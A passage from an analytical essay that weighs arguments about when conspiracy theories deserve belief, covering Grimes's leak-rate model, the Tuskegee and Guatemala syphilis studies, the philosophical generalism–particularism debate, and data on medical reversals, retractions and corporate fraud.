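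The same is true of the moon landings. Hagen thinks a few hundred people might have been able to fake them. With 300 people, Grimes's formula gives only about a 7 percent chance of exposure between 1969 and 2026. Hagen cites a better objection from the sociologist Ted Goertzel, that astronomers in the Soviet Union and elsewhere tracked the flight. The Soviet Union would have gained enormously by exposing a fake, and it did not need anyone at NASA to find one.

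Some conspiracy theories require a large number of conspirators. Ross grants this for the claim that scientists have invented climate change, since about 150,000 of them published on the subject between 1991 and 2015. If half had known of a fraud, 75,000 people would have had to keep it quiet, and at Grimes's lowest leak rate the chance of exposure would have passed 95 percent in about 11 years. Other theories need only a few conspirators. Keeley argues that a plot must grow to include each investigator who finds nothing, but Ross replies that the plotters may only need to fool the investigators. A handful of agents who hide their part in a failed operation do not have to recruit the police, the courts and the newspapers, as long as none of these institutions can find proof.

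### Learning from the secrets that came out

All three of Grimes's cases are secrets that were eventually exposed. Tsapos's doctoral thesis in philosophy, *Dimensions of Conspiracy* (2025), argues that Grimes's figures therefore estimate how fast a plot fails if it is going to be exposed at some point, not how likely plots in general are to fail.

Invented figures show how large the difference could be. Suppose half of all plots are careless, with a 10 percent yearly rate of exposure, and half are careful, with a 0.1 percent rate. After 20 years, 86 percent of the careless plots and 2 percent of the careful ones have been exposed, so about 98 percent of exposed plots are careless. An investigator who studied only the exposed plots would take the rate to be 10 percent and expect fewer than one plot in 50 to remain hidden after 40 years, when in fact nearly half would.

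Grimes acknowledged that using exposed cases might make the leak rate too high, but thought his other assumptions were cautious enough to compensate. He also pointed out that even small plots such as Watergate came out quickly, but Watergate is another exposed case. His inflated head counts do lower the estimated rate, perhaps thirtyfold for PRISM if only 1,000 people knew. Nobody can say whether that is enough to offset the unknown number of secrets that nobody has found.

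Luck can also distort the estimates, since each rests on the date of a single event. Grimes assumed that PRISM had at least an even chance of being exposed within six years. But Hagen stresses how unusual Snowden was in giving up his career, running great risks and carrying out the operation with extreme care. If the chance of such an exposure within six years was one in ten, the leak rate falls to 0.59 in a million, and 22,000 people could keep a secret for 232 years before the chance of exposure reached 95 percent.

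Ross also disputes the assumption that people act independently. Someone who has kept a secret for twenty years is more likely to go on keeping it than someone who learned it last month. And when a boss can threaten subordinates, many people's silence depends on one person's. Ross doubts that researchers could measure the leak rate directly. They would have to find volunteers inclined to deceive and untroubled by guilt, then threaten them with ruin if they talked, which no ethics committee would allow.

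Dentith also objects that no member of the plot exposed any of the three secrets. Snowden found out about programmes he had not designed, and Whitehurst was checking work that others had done badly. Peter Buxtun, who exposed the Tuskegee study, worked elsewhere in the Public Health Service. Hagen partly defends Grimes, because all three men worked for the institution concerned, and employees are more likely than outsiders to stumble on what it is hiding. But then the leak rate would measure the chance that an employee both discovers a secret and exposes it. That chance depends on how well the institution keeps its departments apart, and the formula has no term for this separation.

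One leak is not always enough to expose a secret. In 2006, before Snowden, the telephone technician Mark Klein alleged that his company, AT&T, was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also tried to raise the alarm. Hagen records that little came of these warnings. Snowden's later disclosures were backed by documents. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors, and the bureau dismissed him after he went outside it. A believer can therefore answer "somebody would have talked" by saying that somebody did and nobody listened. That answer is fair when the person who talked had evidence that others could check, but deathbed confessions and drunken remarks turn up in false stories as well as true ones.

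### Tuskegee, where hardly anyone had to keep quiet

Syphilis is a bacterial infection, usually passed on through sex, that can damage the heart and brain years later. In 1932 the Public Health Service began to follow 399 Black men with the disease and 201 without it in Macon County, Alabama, around the town of Tuskegee. Its doctors wanted to see what untreated syphilis did. They told the men that they had "bad blood" and gave them check-ups, meals and burial insurance, but no proper treatment. By 1947 doctors knew that penicillin cured the disease, but the study's staff still withheld it. When the study ended in 1972, at least 28 of the men, and perhaps more than 100, had died of syphilis.

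The 399 men already had syphilis when the study began. Many people believe that the doctors injected them with it, but that is false, and there is no evidence for adding it to what was already a bad enough story.

The study's doctors deceived the men in it but reported their work openly to the medical profession. They published their first results in 1936, under a title that included the words "untreated syphilis", and further reports followed every few years. In 1965 Irwin Schatz, a Detroit heart specialist who had read one of the papers, wrote to its lead author to protest and got no answer. Buxtun complained to his superiors in 1966 and again in 1968, and a committee met in 1969 and decided to continue the study. A group of Black professionals that included Bill Jenkins, who worked for the Public Health Service, sent an editorial to The New York Times and The Washington Post, but Hagen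 reports that nothing came of it. In 1972 Buxtun took the story to the Associated Press, and the study ended within months.

In 1970, anybody with access to a medical library could have read that government doctors were letting men in Macon County go untreated for syphilis in order to study them. Most of the doctors who read about it seem to have seen nothing to expose. If a local man had accused the government of this, a sceptic might have replied that too many people would have to keep quiet, but the study did not depend on anyone's silence. How likely a person is to leak something depends on whether he thinks it is shameful. The civil servants who repeated a false sentence about infected blood in Britain kept quiet for a similar reason, because they did not think of it as a secret.

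Grimes counted the Tuskegee study from 1947, on the ground that it became unethical only when penicillin was available. But the panel of outside advisers that the US health department appointed in 1972 had concluded that the study was "ethically unjustified in 1932". Hagen makes the same objection and adds that ethics are irrelevant to how long a secret lasted. Counting the full 40 years lowers Tuskegee's leak rate from 4.20 to 2.61 in a million, the lowest of the three cases. At that rate, the vaccine plot takes 54 years instead of 35 to reach a 95 percent chance of exposure.

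Hagen goes too far in treating Tuskegee as proof that nobody can dismiss a theory involving several thousand people over four decades. At Grimes's lowest leak rate, a secret known to 6,700 people, his own count for Tuskegee, had about a one-in-three chance of lasting 40 years, so one such case is unsurprising. It shows that such secrets are possible, but showing that they are common would take many more cases. The larger problem is that the Tuskegee researchers described their study in print, so it is weak evidence about people who are trying to hide something.

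### Guatemala, where the secret held

While the Alabama study was running, the Public Health Service did deliberately infect people with syphilis in Guatemala. From 1946 to 1948, a team led by one of its doctors, John Cutler, tested whether penicillin and other treatments could prevent sexually transmitted diseases. The team paid infected prostitutes to have sex with prisoners and soldiers. When that infected too few people, the doctors scraped the men's skin and put the bacteria on it. They also infected patients in a psychiatric hospital.

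The US Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues reported on the experiments in 2011. It found that the researchers had deliberately exposed 1,308 people to syphilis, gonorrhoea or chancroid, and it found surviving records of some form of treatment for only 678 of them. Roughly 5,500 people were involved in the research as a whole, and 83 of them had died by the end of 1953, though the commission could not establish how many of those deaths the experiments had caused.

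These doctors knew they had something to hide. They misled their subjects and limited what they told other people. According to a colleague's letter, the surgeon general, Thomas Parran, remarked that nobody could do such an experiment in the United States. Cutler never published the results of the deliberate infections. He later worked on the Tuskegee study, and in 1990 he gave his papers to the University of Pittsburgh. The historian Susan Reverby came across the Guatemalan records there while she was writing about Tuskegee. Cutler died in 2003, and the US government apologised in October 2010, some 62 years after the experiments ended.

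Nobody has a reliable count of the people who knew, but they included the team, its superiors in Washington, and Guatemalan officials and hospital staff. If 100 people knew, the chance of exposure within 62 years is 2.5 percent at Grimes's lowest leak rate and 78 percent at his highest. The long silence is therefore a little over four times as probable at the lowest rate as at the highest. This ratio overstates the evidence for a low leak rate, because the calculation assumes that all 100 people were alive until 2010.

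Yet if Grimes had used the Guatemala study to calibrate his model, the people who kept that secret would have looked indiscreet. With 100 people and 62 years, his equation gives a leak rate of 112 in a million, which is 27 times the rate for PRISM, a secret that lasted only six years. This happens because, for most cases, the equation gives a rate of roughly 0.7 divided by the product of the number of people and the number of years. A large agency whose secret leaked quickly can therefore have a lower calculated leak rate than a small team that kept its secret for decades.

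It is also unclear whether the secret leaked in Grimes's sense. He counts accidental release by a conspirator as a leak, and Cutler handed over the papers himself, 42 years after the experiments, apparently without shame. For years afterwards, any reader could have asked for them at a university archive. If he had thrown them away, historians might still not know what he did, and Guatemala would be missing from lists of failed conspiracies.

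## Whether conspiracy theories as a class deserve less initial belief

The argument that somebody would have talked is strong against a plot of thousands but weak against a plot of five. Many people nonetheless doubt conspiracy theories of every size, and treat the name itself as a reason for doubt. Philosophers call this position generalism. In Bayesian terms, generalists give a theory a lower prior probability because it is a conspiracy theory, before looking at the evidence. Particularists hold that only the evidence in each case counts. Joel Buenting and Jason Taylor introduced the two names in 2010, and particularism has become the dominant view among philosophers who work on the subject.

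Generalism fails under the neutral definition. Julius Caesar's killers conspired, as did al-Qaeda, and nobody thinks historians should doubt either account for that reason. Generalists therefore have a narrower class in mind, but they define it differently from one argument to the next.

### The traces a plot leaves

*Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories* (Boudry, 2022) starts from the philosopher David Lewis's observation that an event usually leaves far more traces than anyone needs to infer it. This is why the perfect crime is so difficult. A murderer who wipes away the fingerprints must still deal separately with the footprints, the flakes of skin and the disturbed dust. A conspiracy involves several people planning over time, so it should leave even more traces. Al-Qaeda tried to hide its preparations for the attacks of 11 September 2001, yet the CIA and the FBI together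 had enough information to work out the plan if they had shared it. On the evening of the attacks, the CIA's director could already tell the president who was responsible. The rival theory, that the American government blew up the towers, would have required weeks of work inside occupied buildings. Thousands of people have searched for evidence of that work, and none has produced a document, a phone record or a confession.

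This reasoning is stronger for plots that leave many traces. In an invented example where conspirators can erase any one trace 80 percent of the time, a plot that leaves 30 independent traces has about one chance in 800 of leaving nothing to find, while a plot that leaves three has about an even chance. One raid can also remove many traces at once, as the KGB's did in Sverdlovsk. The KGB missed some, much as Boudry would predict, but outsiders could not use them for thirteen years. Boudry accepts that missing evidence counts less against a conspiracy in closed societies, and less still when nobody has looked properly.

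The argument therefore works against elaborate plots in open societies after a serious search. A particularist can accept this, because the argument weighs the missing evidence in each case. Boudry answers that small theories tend to grow. A plot to hire Lee Harvey Oswald to shoot President Kennedy might need only a few people. But the Warren Commission, the official inquiry, concluded that Oswald had acted alone, and a believer has to explain that conclusion. If the commission was in on the plot, the plot is larger and should have left more traces, which makes their absence harder to explain. Keeley's argument about spreading distrust is similar, and Ross's reply to it, that the plotters may simply have fooled the commission, applies here too. So Boudry has shown that small theories tend to grow, not that they must. He concludes that a conspiracy hypothesis is no longer rational once it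 needs impossibly clever and powerful plotters to save it.

Boudry also gives a recipe for making a conspiracy theory about any event. The theorist treats the official account as a cover-up, collects the details it leaves unexplained, and accuses somebody who benefited. The theorist then takes missing evidence as proof of the plotters' skill and counts critics of the theory among the plotters. The recipe works even on real conspiracies. Some people believe, for example, that Nixon's enemies staged Watergate to remove him. Boudry argues that the existence of such theories is hardly evidence of a plot, since every major event attracts them whether or not anyone plotted.

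That is right, but it supports less than Boudry wants. If conspiracy theories are equally likely to appear whether or not there was a plot, the likelihood ratio is 1, and hearing one should neither raise nor lower the odds of a plot. His suspicion has to come from a low prior probability of hidden plots, which the recipe can't supply.

The recipe does count against each particular theory, because it produces many rival theories. In a 2013 Gallup poll, 61 percent of Americans thought that Oswald had not acted alone. When asked who was behind the killing, 13 percent named the Mafia and 13 percent the federal government, while smaller groups named the CIA, Cuba, Lyndon Johnson, the Soviet Union and others. If there were a 40 percent chance that exactly one of eight equally likely suspects was responsible, each suspect would have a 5 percent chance of being the one. A person could then reasonably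 suspect a plot while disbelieving every theory about who was in it.

### The record of past theories

A low prior could instead come from history. Harris (2022), in *Some problems with particularism*, defines conspiracy theories as allegations of conspiracy that contradict the consensus of the relevant experts, meaning people with the right credentials and positions, whether or not they are reliable. He agrees with particularists that the evidence must settle each case, but argues that most past conspiracy theories have been false, so a new one probably is too. There are a huge number of these theories. When a cargo ship blocked the Suez Canal in 2021, some people linked it to Hillary Clinton. When Donald Trump gave his farewell address in front of 17 flags, QAnon followers took the number as a sign because Q is the seventeenth letter of the alphabet. Many conspiracy theories also contradict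 one another, so most must be false even if the experts are unreliable.

Harris adds that a conspiracy theory's fit with the evidence is a poor sign that it is true. Believers can make almost any conspiracy theory fit by enlarging the plot, so most false ones fit too.

Harris's argument from the record depends on which theories are counted together. Suppose that, of 1,000 conspiracy theories, 990 resemble the one about the flags and are all false, while the other ten accuse a particular department of hiding a particular mistake, one of them correctly. A theory picked at random then has a one in 1,000 chance of being true, but an accusation against a department has a one in ten chance. Harris replies that people can tell sensible theories from absurd ones only by looking more closely, and that he is describing the probability before they look. But people learn what a theory is about when they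 hear it, and that is often enough to put it in a narrower reference class. A talk at the philosophy conference AAP (2026) raised the related objection that generalism must be stronger than an initial doubt that evidence may remove. To justify dismissing a theory, the doubt has to survive at least a first look at the details.

The definition also affects how often conspiracy theories turn out to be true. The British campaigners who accused ministers of misleading them about infected blood contradicted the official account, so they were conspiracy theorists by Coady's definition. They may not have been by Harris's, since a High Court judge had already found against the government on screening, and there was hardly an expert consensus on its side. Leaving out theories on which experts disagree probably removes many that later proved true, and makes the record of the rest look worse. Doubt about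 the rest may well be justified, but people also use "conspiracy theory" for the theories this definition leaves out.

Harris's argument allows for experts being wrong about some things. He points out that nutrition scientists often change their minds, yet a diet they reject is still a poor bet. But expert rejection is weaker evidence if someone has engineered it. *Contrarianism, conspiracy theories and epistemic forgeries* (2025) makes the particularist case that people can fabricate the appearance of official authority well enough to mislead experts and the public alike. The 1988 Soviet presentation on Sverdlovsk, with its doctors and autopsy photographs, fits that description, even if some of the doctors were sincere.

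### Reading the conspirators' minds

A conspiracy theory explains an event by what people wanted and believed. Mandik (2007), in *Shit Happens*, thinks such explanations are unusually hard to tell apart from their rivals, because many sets of beliefs and desires fit the same behaviour. If a woman leaves a building by the front door, she presumably wanted to go out and believed that the door led outside. But that explains her action only if she had no other belief that would have stopped her, such as that opening the door would set off a bomb. The number of possible explanations multiplies when several people act on guesses about one another's thoughts. By Mandik's count, one theory about the Oklahoma City bombing depends on ten claims about what federal agents and the bomber, Timothy McVeigh, wanted, believed or did not know. An investigator can ask the woman why she left, but asking conspirators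 is useless if the theory is that they are lying. Mandik concludes that people have no more reason to believe a conspiracy theory than to say that such things just happen.

This goes too far, because explanations that fit the same facts need not be equally probable. Few people who walk out of a building are thinking about bombs, for example. The argument would also undermine most explanations of wars and treaties, and Mandik admits that secrecy is only part of the difficulty. He exempts the account that blames al-Qaeda for the 2001 attacks, because the plot did not stay secret. But then the objection does not apply when there are recordings, documents or a confession. It is a fair warning only about theories that infer a plot from motive alone. Even with the documents he had, Langstaff could reach only a tentative conclusion about why somebody had destroyed the infected blood files.

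Noordhof (2025), in *Sub-Category Generalism About Conspiracy Theories*, uses a similar point but gives up any claim about the whole class. He argues that it is a mistake, by default, to believe a conspiracy theory with any of these features:

- It contradicts an official account that has good expert support.
- It contradicts most of the experts who reached their views independently of one another.
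- Its supporters answer contrary evidence by adjusting the theory, and never test the adjustments.
- It explains events by people's motives without enough knowledge of those people to limit which motives it may give them.

The last feature is the most original. Psychologists can't predict in detail what an individual will do, so a conspiracy theorist can nearly always find motives that fit the facts. The theorist also easily forgets that real plotters boast, panic and betray one another. Noordhof compares this to gossip about why a friend did something, which sensible people treat as an interesting guess. He accepts that strong evidence can outweigh all these features, and that a theory with them deserves some credence, though not enough to believe it.

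Particularists can reply that expert disagreement is simply evidence against a theory, and that they always wanted people to weigh the evidence. Noordhof answers that the disagreement is also a sign that the believer may have reasoned badly, much as tiredness is a reason to check a sum whatever the total. The practical difference is small. Dentith has accepted that some theories have suspicious features, and would use those features to decide which theories to investigate first. Noordhof would add that nobody should believe such a theory before it has been investigated.

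As Noordhof recognises, the third feature depends on how people defend a theory, so only some believers' versions of a theory may have it. Meselson's account of Sverdlovsk also assumed that officials had removed evidence, but his team tested it.

### Judging theories one at a time

In *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence*, Dentith examines the kinds of evidence supposedly typical of conspiracy theorists and finds none of them improper in itself. The best known kind is the unexplained detail, which Keeley calls "errant data". Anyone with a rival explanation will have some to cite, and sometimes it is decisive. For example, North Korea's government said that its leader's half-brother, Kim Jong Nam, had died of a heart attack, and blamed contrary reports on a conspiracy against the country, but he had died of poisoning by the nerve agent VX. Historians select their evidence, as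 conspiracy theorists do. Governments also rely on secret evidence, as the American and British governments did before they invaded Iraq in 2003.

Details that seem too convenient are harder to judge. After the 2001 attacks, a passer-by near the World Trade Center found a hijacker's passport in surprisingly good condition, and some people suspect that someone planted it. Dentith points out that nobody can tell a lucky find from a planted one without some view of how often the authorities plant evidence. Noordhof uses a lottery to illustrate the mistake of ignoring such background chances. Any one ticket is very unlikely to win a fair lottery, but its winning is no reason to call the lottery rigged unless there was already a reasonable chance that someone had rigged it for that ticket.

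Dentith shows that no kind of evidence disqualifies a theory. But theories that rest mostly on unexplained details could still be true less often than other theories, and Harris's argument is about how often they are true.

Steve Clarke suggested that conspiracy theorists make the fundamental attribution error, which means explaining people's actions by their character and neglecting their circumstances. Coady, also a particularist, replied that Clarke was making the same error, because he explained the theorists' behaviour by a disposition to reason badly. This reply is clever but unconvincing, since a psychologist can describe one disposition without exaggerating the importance of dispositions in general. Clarke's point is a useful warning about particular cases. For example, the false statements about infected blood looked like the work of liars, but incentives explained most of them better.

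Coady also thinks that people who are "excessively unwilling to believe in conspiracy" help conspirators escape detection. Charles Pigden, who calls the general suspicion of conspiracy theories a superstition, wants people to be willing to investigate them. Both points are reasons to investigate a theory, but they don't make it more probable. Even an improbable theory can be worth investigating if its truth would have major consequences. Patrick Stokes, however, has pointed out that false accusations harm innocent people.

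*When to Dismiss Conspiracy Theories Out of Hand* points out that few of us are competent to evaluate the evidence for a conspiracy theory, so when we reject one, we nearly always do so on the word of a source we trust. This is reasonable only if the source deserves that trust.

### What remains when the definition is fixed

Boudry and Napolitano (2023) want philosophers to stop using the terms generalism and particularism, because either side can win by choosing a definition of "conspiracy theory". Some conspiracy theories are obviously worth believing if the term covers every theory about a conspiracy, but none is if it covers only irrational ones. They suggest speaking instead of "lumpers", who look for patterns among bad theories, and "splitters", who focus on differences.

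Dentith and Tsapos (2024), in *Why We Should Talk about Generalism and Particularism*, reply that particularists have argued for their definitions. Anyone asking whether it is irrational to believe conspiracy theories cannot start with a definition that makes it irrational. Dentith and Tsapos also point out that Coady and Hagen, who are particularists, require a conspiracy theory to contradict an official account. This is their best point, because it shows that particularism does not depend on the widest definition. They think lumpers and splitters are generalists and particularists under new names. Alexios Stamatiadis-Bréhier, who co-signed the reply, agrees with most of it but thinks some clusters of theories deserve suspicion.

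Hagen, another co-signer, grants that no philosopher would dismiss every theory that fits the widest definition. He objects that other people use the phrase "conspiracy theory" to ridicule a view without defining it, which lets them switch between meanings. One of his examples is the laboratory origin of COVID-19, where suspicion of the bioweapon theory carried over to the claim that the virus leaked by accident.

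Thorpe and Kallestrup (2025), in *Genuine Generalism*, agree that the dispute as it stands is merely verbal, but think that an analysis of the ordinary concept can revive it. On their definition, the testimony of "epistemic superiors", people better placed to know, undermines a conspiracy theory, and this makes generalism true. But these superiors are difficult to recognise. In 1988 the Soviet doctors seemed better placed to know than anyone in their American audiences, and they were wrong. A person who has to work out who is better placed to know before calling something a "conspiracy theory" can't use the phrase as a shortcut.

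| What counts as a conspiracy theory | Who uses the definition | What follows for generalism |
|---|---|---|
| Any explanation that gives a conspiracy a main role | Dentith | It is false |
| One that contradicts an official account | Coady, Hagen | It depends on how far officials deserve trust |
| One that contradicts the consensus of relevant experts | Harris | It depends on how often such theories have been false |
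| One that the testimony of better-placed people undermines | Thorpe and Kallestrup | It is true |
| One that needs impossibly clever and powerful plotters | Boudry | It is true by definition |

A factual disagreement remains in the second and third rows. If people who contradict officials or experts are nearly always wrong, their theories deserve a low prior, and philosophers can't find out how often they are wrong by analysing the phrase "conspiracy theory". The choice of examples also matters. *Rethinking Conspiracy Theories* objects to generalism by distinguishing the theories that dominant institutions spread from those that other people spread. The Russian general's claim that sabotage caused the Sverdlovsk deaths belongs in the first group.

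### Why the plot can seem the simpler story

None of these arguments explains why believers so often feel that Occam's razor is on their side. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, offer an explanation. They take Bayes' theorem and write it in logarithms, so that the reasons for believing an explanation H add up:

log P(H | all the facts) = sum of log P(each fact | H) + log [P(all the facts | H) / product of P(each fact | H)] + log P(H) + a constant.

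The first term, which Wojtowicz and DeDeo call descriptiveness, measures how well the explanation predicts each fact taken alone. The second, co-explanation, measures how much better it predicts the facts together than it would if they were unconnected. Simplicity belongs in the third term, the prior. A good reasoner gives the terms equal weight. Wojtowicz and DeDeo suggest that a conspiracy theorist gives too much weight to co-explanation and too little to simplicity.

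Suppose five odd events happen in a town hall in one month, each with a 10 percent chance of happening in the ordinary way. If they are unconnected, the chance of all five is one in 100,000. Now suppose that under a plot each event would still have a 10 percent chance on its own, but once one had happened, each of the others would follow with a probability of 90 percent. The chance of all five would then be 6.6 percent, which is 6,561 times as high. But suppose also that connecting each of the other four events with the first requires the assumption that one more official joined in, and that each such assumption has a probability of one in ten. Together the four assumptions divide the theory's prior probability by 10,000, which more than cancels the gain. Someone who notices how neatly the plot connects the events but does not count the officials will think it by far the better explanation.

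Wojtowicz and DeDeo describe conspiracy theories as both unified and elaborate. The theories simplify the world by connecting everything, but they do so through hidden causes, which multiply as believers explain away contrary evidence. The theory that health agencies hide a link between vaccines and autism grew this way.

Some evidence suggests that believers overrate connections. People prone to paranormal thinking are more likely to make the mistake in the Linda problem, where the feminist detail ties together what subjects know about her. In another experiment, people became more inclined to believe conspiracy theories after researchers led them to see false patterns in stock returns. But people do not always prefer the explanation that connects more. When researchers asked why a woman painted her nails in the shower, subjects tended to prefer the explanation that she was protecting an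 antique rug over the explanation that she was obsessive-compulsive, though the second would account for much else about her.

Connecting many facts is also a merit. If one decision brought all four officials into the town-hall plot, the plot's probability falls by a factor far smaller than 10,000, and the plot may be the better explanation. The true account of the Sverdlovsk deaths used a single cause to connect facts that the official account had to explain one by one.

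## How often institutions err and how often they deceive

Giving officials the benefit of the doubt assumes that when institutions get things wrong, they have usually made an honest mistake. According to a British proverb, if you have to choose between a cock-up and a conspiracy, you should choose the cock-up. Daniel Davies (2004), in *None Dare Call It Conspiracy*, looked for evidence to support the proverb and found rigorous studies "surprisingly thin on the ground". He asked what would follow if the share of cock-ups was only 75 percent, rather than the 99 percent some people suggest.

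Measuring directly how often institutions err and how often they deceive would require a complete list of official health statements, each classified as true, mistaken or deceitful. Such a list would be very hard to compile, because whoever classified the statements would count successful lies as true or as honest mistakes. The nearest substitutes are data from medical trials, retracted papers and company accounts, and their results differ greatly.

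### Treatments that turned out not to work

Doctors adopt many treatments before anyone has tested them properly. Researchers call it a medical reversal when a trial later shows that an established treatment is no better than an older or lesser one. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, looked for reversals in 15 years of two leading journals and seven years of a third. They found 3,017 randomised trials, of which 1,644 tested practices already in use. They counted 396 reversals, 13 percent of all the trials and 24 percent of the trials of established practices.

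One reversal concerned compression stockings, which national guidelines recommended, presumably in good faith, to prevent blood clots after a stroke. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, 10 percent of those who wore thigh-length stockings had leg clots, compared with 10.5 percent of those who did not. The stockings also did some harm, with adverse effects in 5 percent of wearers and 1 percent of the others.

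The 24 percent figure probably overstates how much established medicine is mistaken, since researchers have more reason to test practices they already doubt. The rate also varies by field. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* covers cancer journals from 2009 to 2018 and lists 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices, or 13 percent. Systematic reviews, which pool the research on a question, confirmed only about half of the 396 reversals. For the rest, the reviews were inconclusive or had not been done.

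Herrera-Perez and colleagues showed that confident medical advice is often wrong, but not how often the people who gave it were honest. A manufacturer that hid unfavourable results may have helped to make some of these practices standard, and the researchers would have counted those practices with the rest.

### Why journals retract papers

In 2012 Fang and colleagues reviewed all 2,047 retracted papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. They attributed 67.4 percent of the retractions to misconduct and 21.3 percent to error, according to *Can tweets be used to detect problems early with scientific papers?*. Fraud or suspected fraud alone accounted for 43.4 percent, about twice the share for error, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the proverb.

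An older count reached the opposite result. According to *Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature*, Nath and colleagues found that most papers retracted between 1982 and 2002 contained unintentional errors. Two newer counts, *Characteristics of retracted biomedical research papers from Latin American institutions* (2025) and *Retractions in Rheumatology* (2026), agree with Fang's.

| Retracted papers | Number | Misconduct | Honest error |
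|---|---|---|---|
| Medical papers, 1982–2002 | 395 | 27% | 62% |
| All biomedical papers in PubMed, to 2012 | 2,047 | 67% | 21% |
| Latin American biomedical papers | 181 | 63% | 22% |
| Rheumatology papers | 381 | 75% | 15% |

The remaining papers were retracted for other or unidentified reasons. *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* lists further counts, in which misconduct accounts for up to 76 percent of retractions.

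Differing definitions explain some of the variation. *A Comprehensive Survey of Retracted Articles from the Scholarly Literature* draws on retraction notices for 4,232 papers. Of the notices that gave a reason, 20 percent mentioned alleged research misconduct, while 47 percent mentioned publishing misconduct, mainly plagiarism and publishing the same work twice. Publishing a true result twice is cheating, but it doesn't give the public false information. Fang and colleagues warned that some notices are so vague or misleading that they hide fraud, and *Misconduct Policies in High-Impact Biomedical Journals* repeats this warning.

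These figures are weak evidence against the proverb, mainly because journals rarely retract a paper for being wrong. They print a correction if the fault is minor, and they usually leave an honest paper alone if a better trial later contradicts it. Suppose that 1,000 papers are wrong, 950 through honest error and 50 through fraud. If journals retract 2 percent of the honest ones and 80 percent of the fraudulent ones, they retract 19 and 40. Fraud then accounts for 68 percent of retractions but only 5 percent of the wrong papers. Most retractions can therefore involve misconduct even if most mistakes in science are honest.

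### The fraud that nobody catches

Counts of reversals and retractions include only the errors and deceit that have been discovered. This matters more for deceit than for error, because people who make an honest mistake do not at first try to hide it. To estimate how much deceit stays hidden, researchers need a group of cases in which nearly all of it was discovered.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, found a group of closely scrutinized companies among the former clients of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that collapsed after a scandal over the accounts of its client Enron, an energy company. About a fifth of large American companies had used Andersen in 2001. They all had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to examine them closely, as journalists and investors were also doing.

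Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted frauds that had begun by the end of November 2001 and came to light before the end of 2003. They assumed that Andersen's clients had been no more fraudulent than other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all their fraud. On those assumptions, the chance that a fraud comes to light in normal times is

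P(caught | fraud) = share of other companies caught / share of former Andersen clients caught.

The estimated share of frauds that come to light was 0.29 based on frauds that auditors detected and 0.34 based on accounts that companies had to restate. Combining the two gave a best estimate of 0.33, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. In an average year, about 3.4 percent of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by 0.33 gives an estimated 10 percent of large companies committing securities fraud, whether or not it was ever discovered.

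The first assumption seems reasonable. On eight measures from before the collapse, Andersen's clients did not look significantly worse than other companies. In 2004–2006, when the special attention had faded, the two groups again did not differ significantly. The second assumption is too strong, because some fraud must have gone undetected even under this scrutiny, so the estimate of hidden fraud is too low. If the scrutiny exposed only 80 percent of the fraud among Andersen's former clients, the normal chance of detection would be 0.26.

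The estimate rests on few cases, including only 21 frauds that auditors detected. Dyck and colleagues also concede that they could not establish intent, because the companies settled their lawsuits before any verdict. Some of what they call fraud may have been honest error.

The one-in-three figure for companies can't simply be applied to a health department, which has no share price to protect but also no short sellers, who make money by exposing a company's problems. The figure does indicate that deception's share of known failures should be corrected upward. Suppose an investigator lists 100 known failures by health agencies, of which 90 were honest errors and 10 were deceptions. If 90 percent of errors come to light but only a third of deceptions do, the true numbers are 100 and 30, and deception's share is 23 percent instead of 10. Some deceptions on the list will also be misclassified.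 For decades, a list based on ministers' statements would have counted the infected blood in Britain as an unavoidable accident.

### Which cases to count

The answer also depends on the reference class, the set of similar cases used to estimate the rate. Davies suggested testing the proverb on changes of government in African countries between 1960 and 1988. Most of these were coups, which are conspiracies by definition, so anyone who began each inquiry 99 percent sure of a cock-up would usually have been wrong.

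The philosopher Brian Weatherson defended the proverb in the comments on Davies's post. He wrote that many of the coups were cock-ups as well as conspiracies, and that a fairer list would include attempted coups, many of which were bungled. He also thought the proverb was meant for cases where a blunder is plausible from the start, such as the American government's failure to do more against terrorism in the months before September 2001, and not for events that can't happen by accident, such as invasions. He suggested applying it only to things people fail to do, and admitted that leaving out the things they do was a very big exception.

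False official statements don't fit neatly into either category. An official chooses to make a statement but may believe it, so the falsehood may not be deliberate. Weatherson's rule works better for a delayed test or an unread warning. It gives no reason to presume that a detailed false story, like the one about meat in Sverdlovsk, was a blunder.

People who disagree about how common deceit is may also be using different denominators. Suppose agencies make 10,000 statements, of which 1,000 are false and 200 of those are deceptive. Critics allege deceit in 3,000 cases, including 150 of the 200 deceptive ones. The rate of deceit is then 2% of all statements, 20% of false statements and 5% of allegations.

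| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many statements are deceitful? | 200 / 10,000 | 2% |
| How many false statements involve deceit? | 200 / 1,000 | 20% |
| How many accusations of deceit are true? | 150 / 3,000 | 5% |

The right starting rate depends on what one knows. Someone who has heard only an accusation should start from 5 percent. Someone who knows from outside evidence that the statement is false should start from 20 percent, even if nobody has made an accusation. The poor record of past conspiracy theories is about accusations, so it can't show that institutions that turn out to be wrong were nearly always honest. Likewise, a long list of proven official lies would not show that most accusations are true.

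### Judging Hanlon's razor

Hanlon's razor, the advice never to blame malice for what stupidity adequately explains, is a claim about the second row of the table. It is probably the right starting point for mistaken medical advice. Herrera-Perez and colleagues found hundreds of established practices that did not work, and ordinary overconfidence can explain most of them.

The word "never" in Hanlon's razor is harder to defend. If one failure in five involves deceit, the odds in favour of honest error are only 4 to 1, and a single document that is five times as probable under deceit as under honest error would make deceit the more likely explanation. If the figure is one in 100, the document would have to be about 100 times as probable. Trials, retractions and company accounts don't show which figure is closer for health agencies. Hanlon's razor is therefore reasonable advice for someone who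 knows only that an official statement was wrong, but evidence about what the officials knew should quickly override it.

Honest error is a less plausible explanation for a run of mistakes that all help an institution than for a single one, because honest mistakes should sometimes hurt the institution that makes them. If each mistake was as likely to hurt an agency as to help it, the chance that eight in a row would all help is one in 256. Such a run is a good reason to look at the records, but it wouldn't prove that anyone lied, since people tend to check unwelcome figures more carefully than welcome ones and can do so without noticing.

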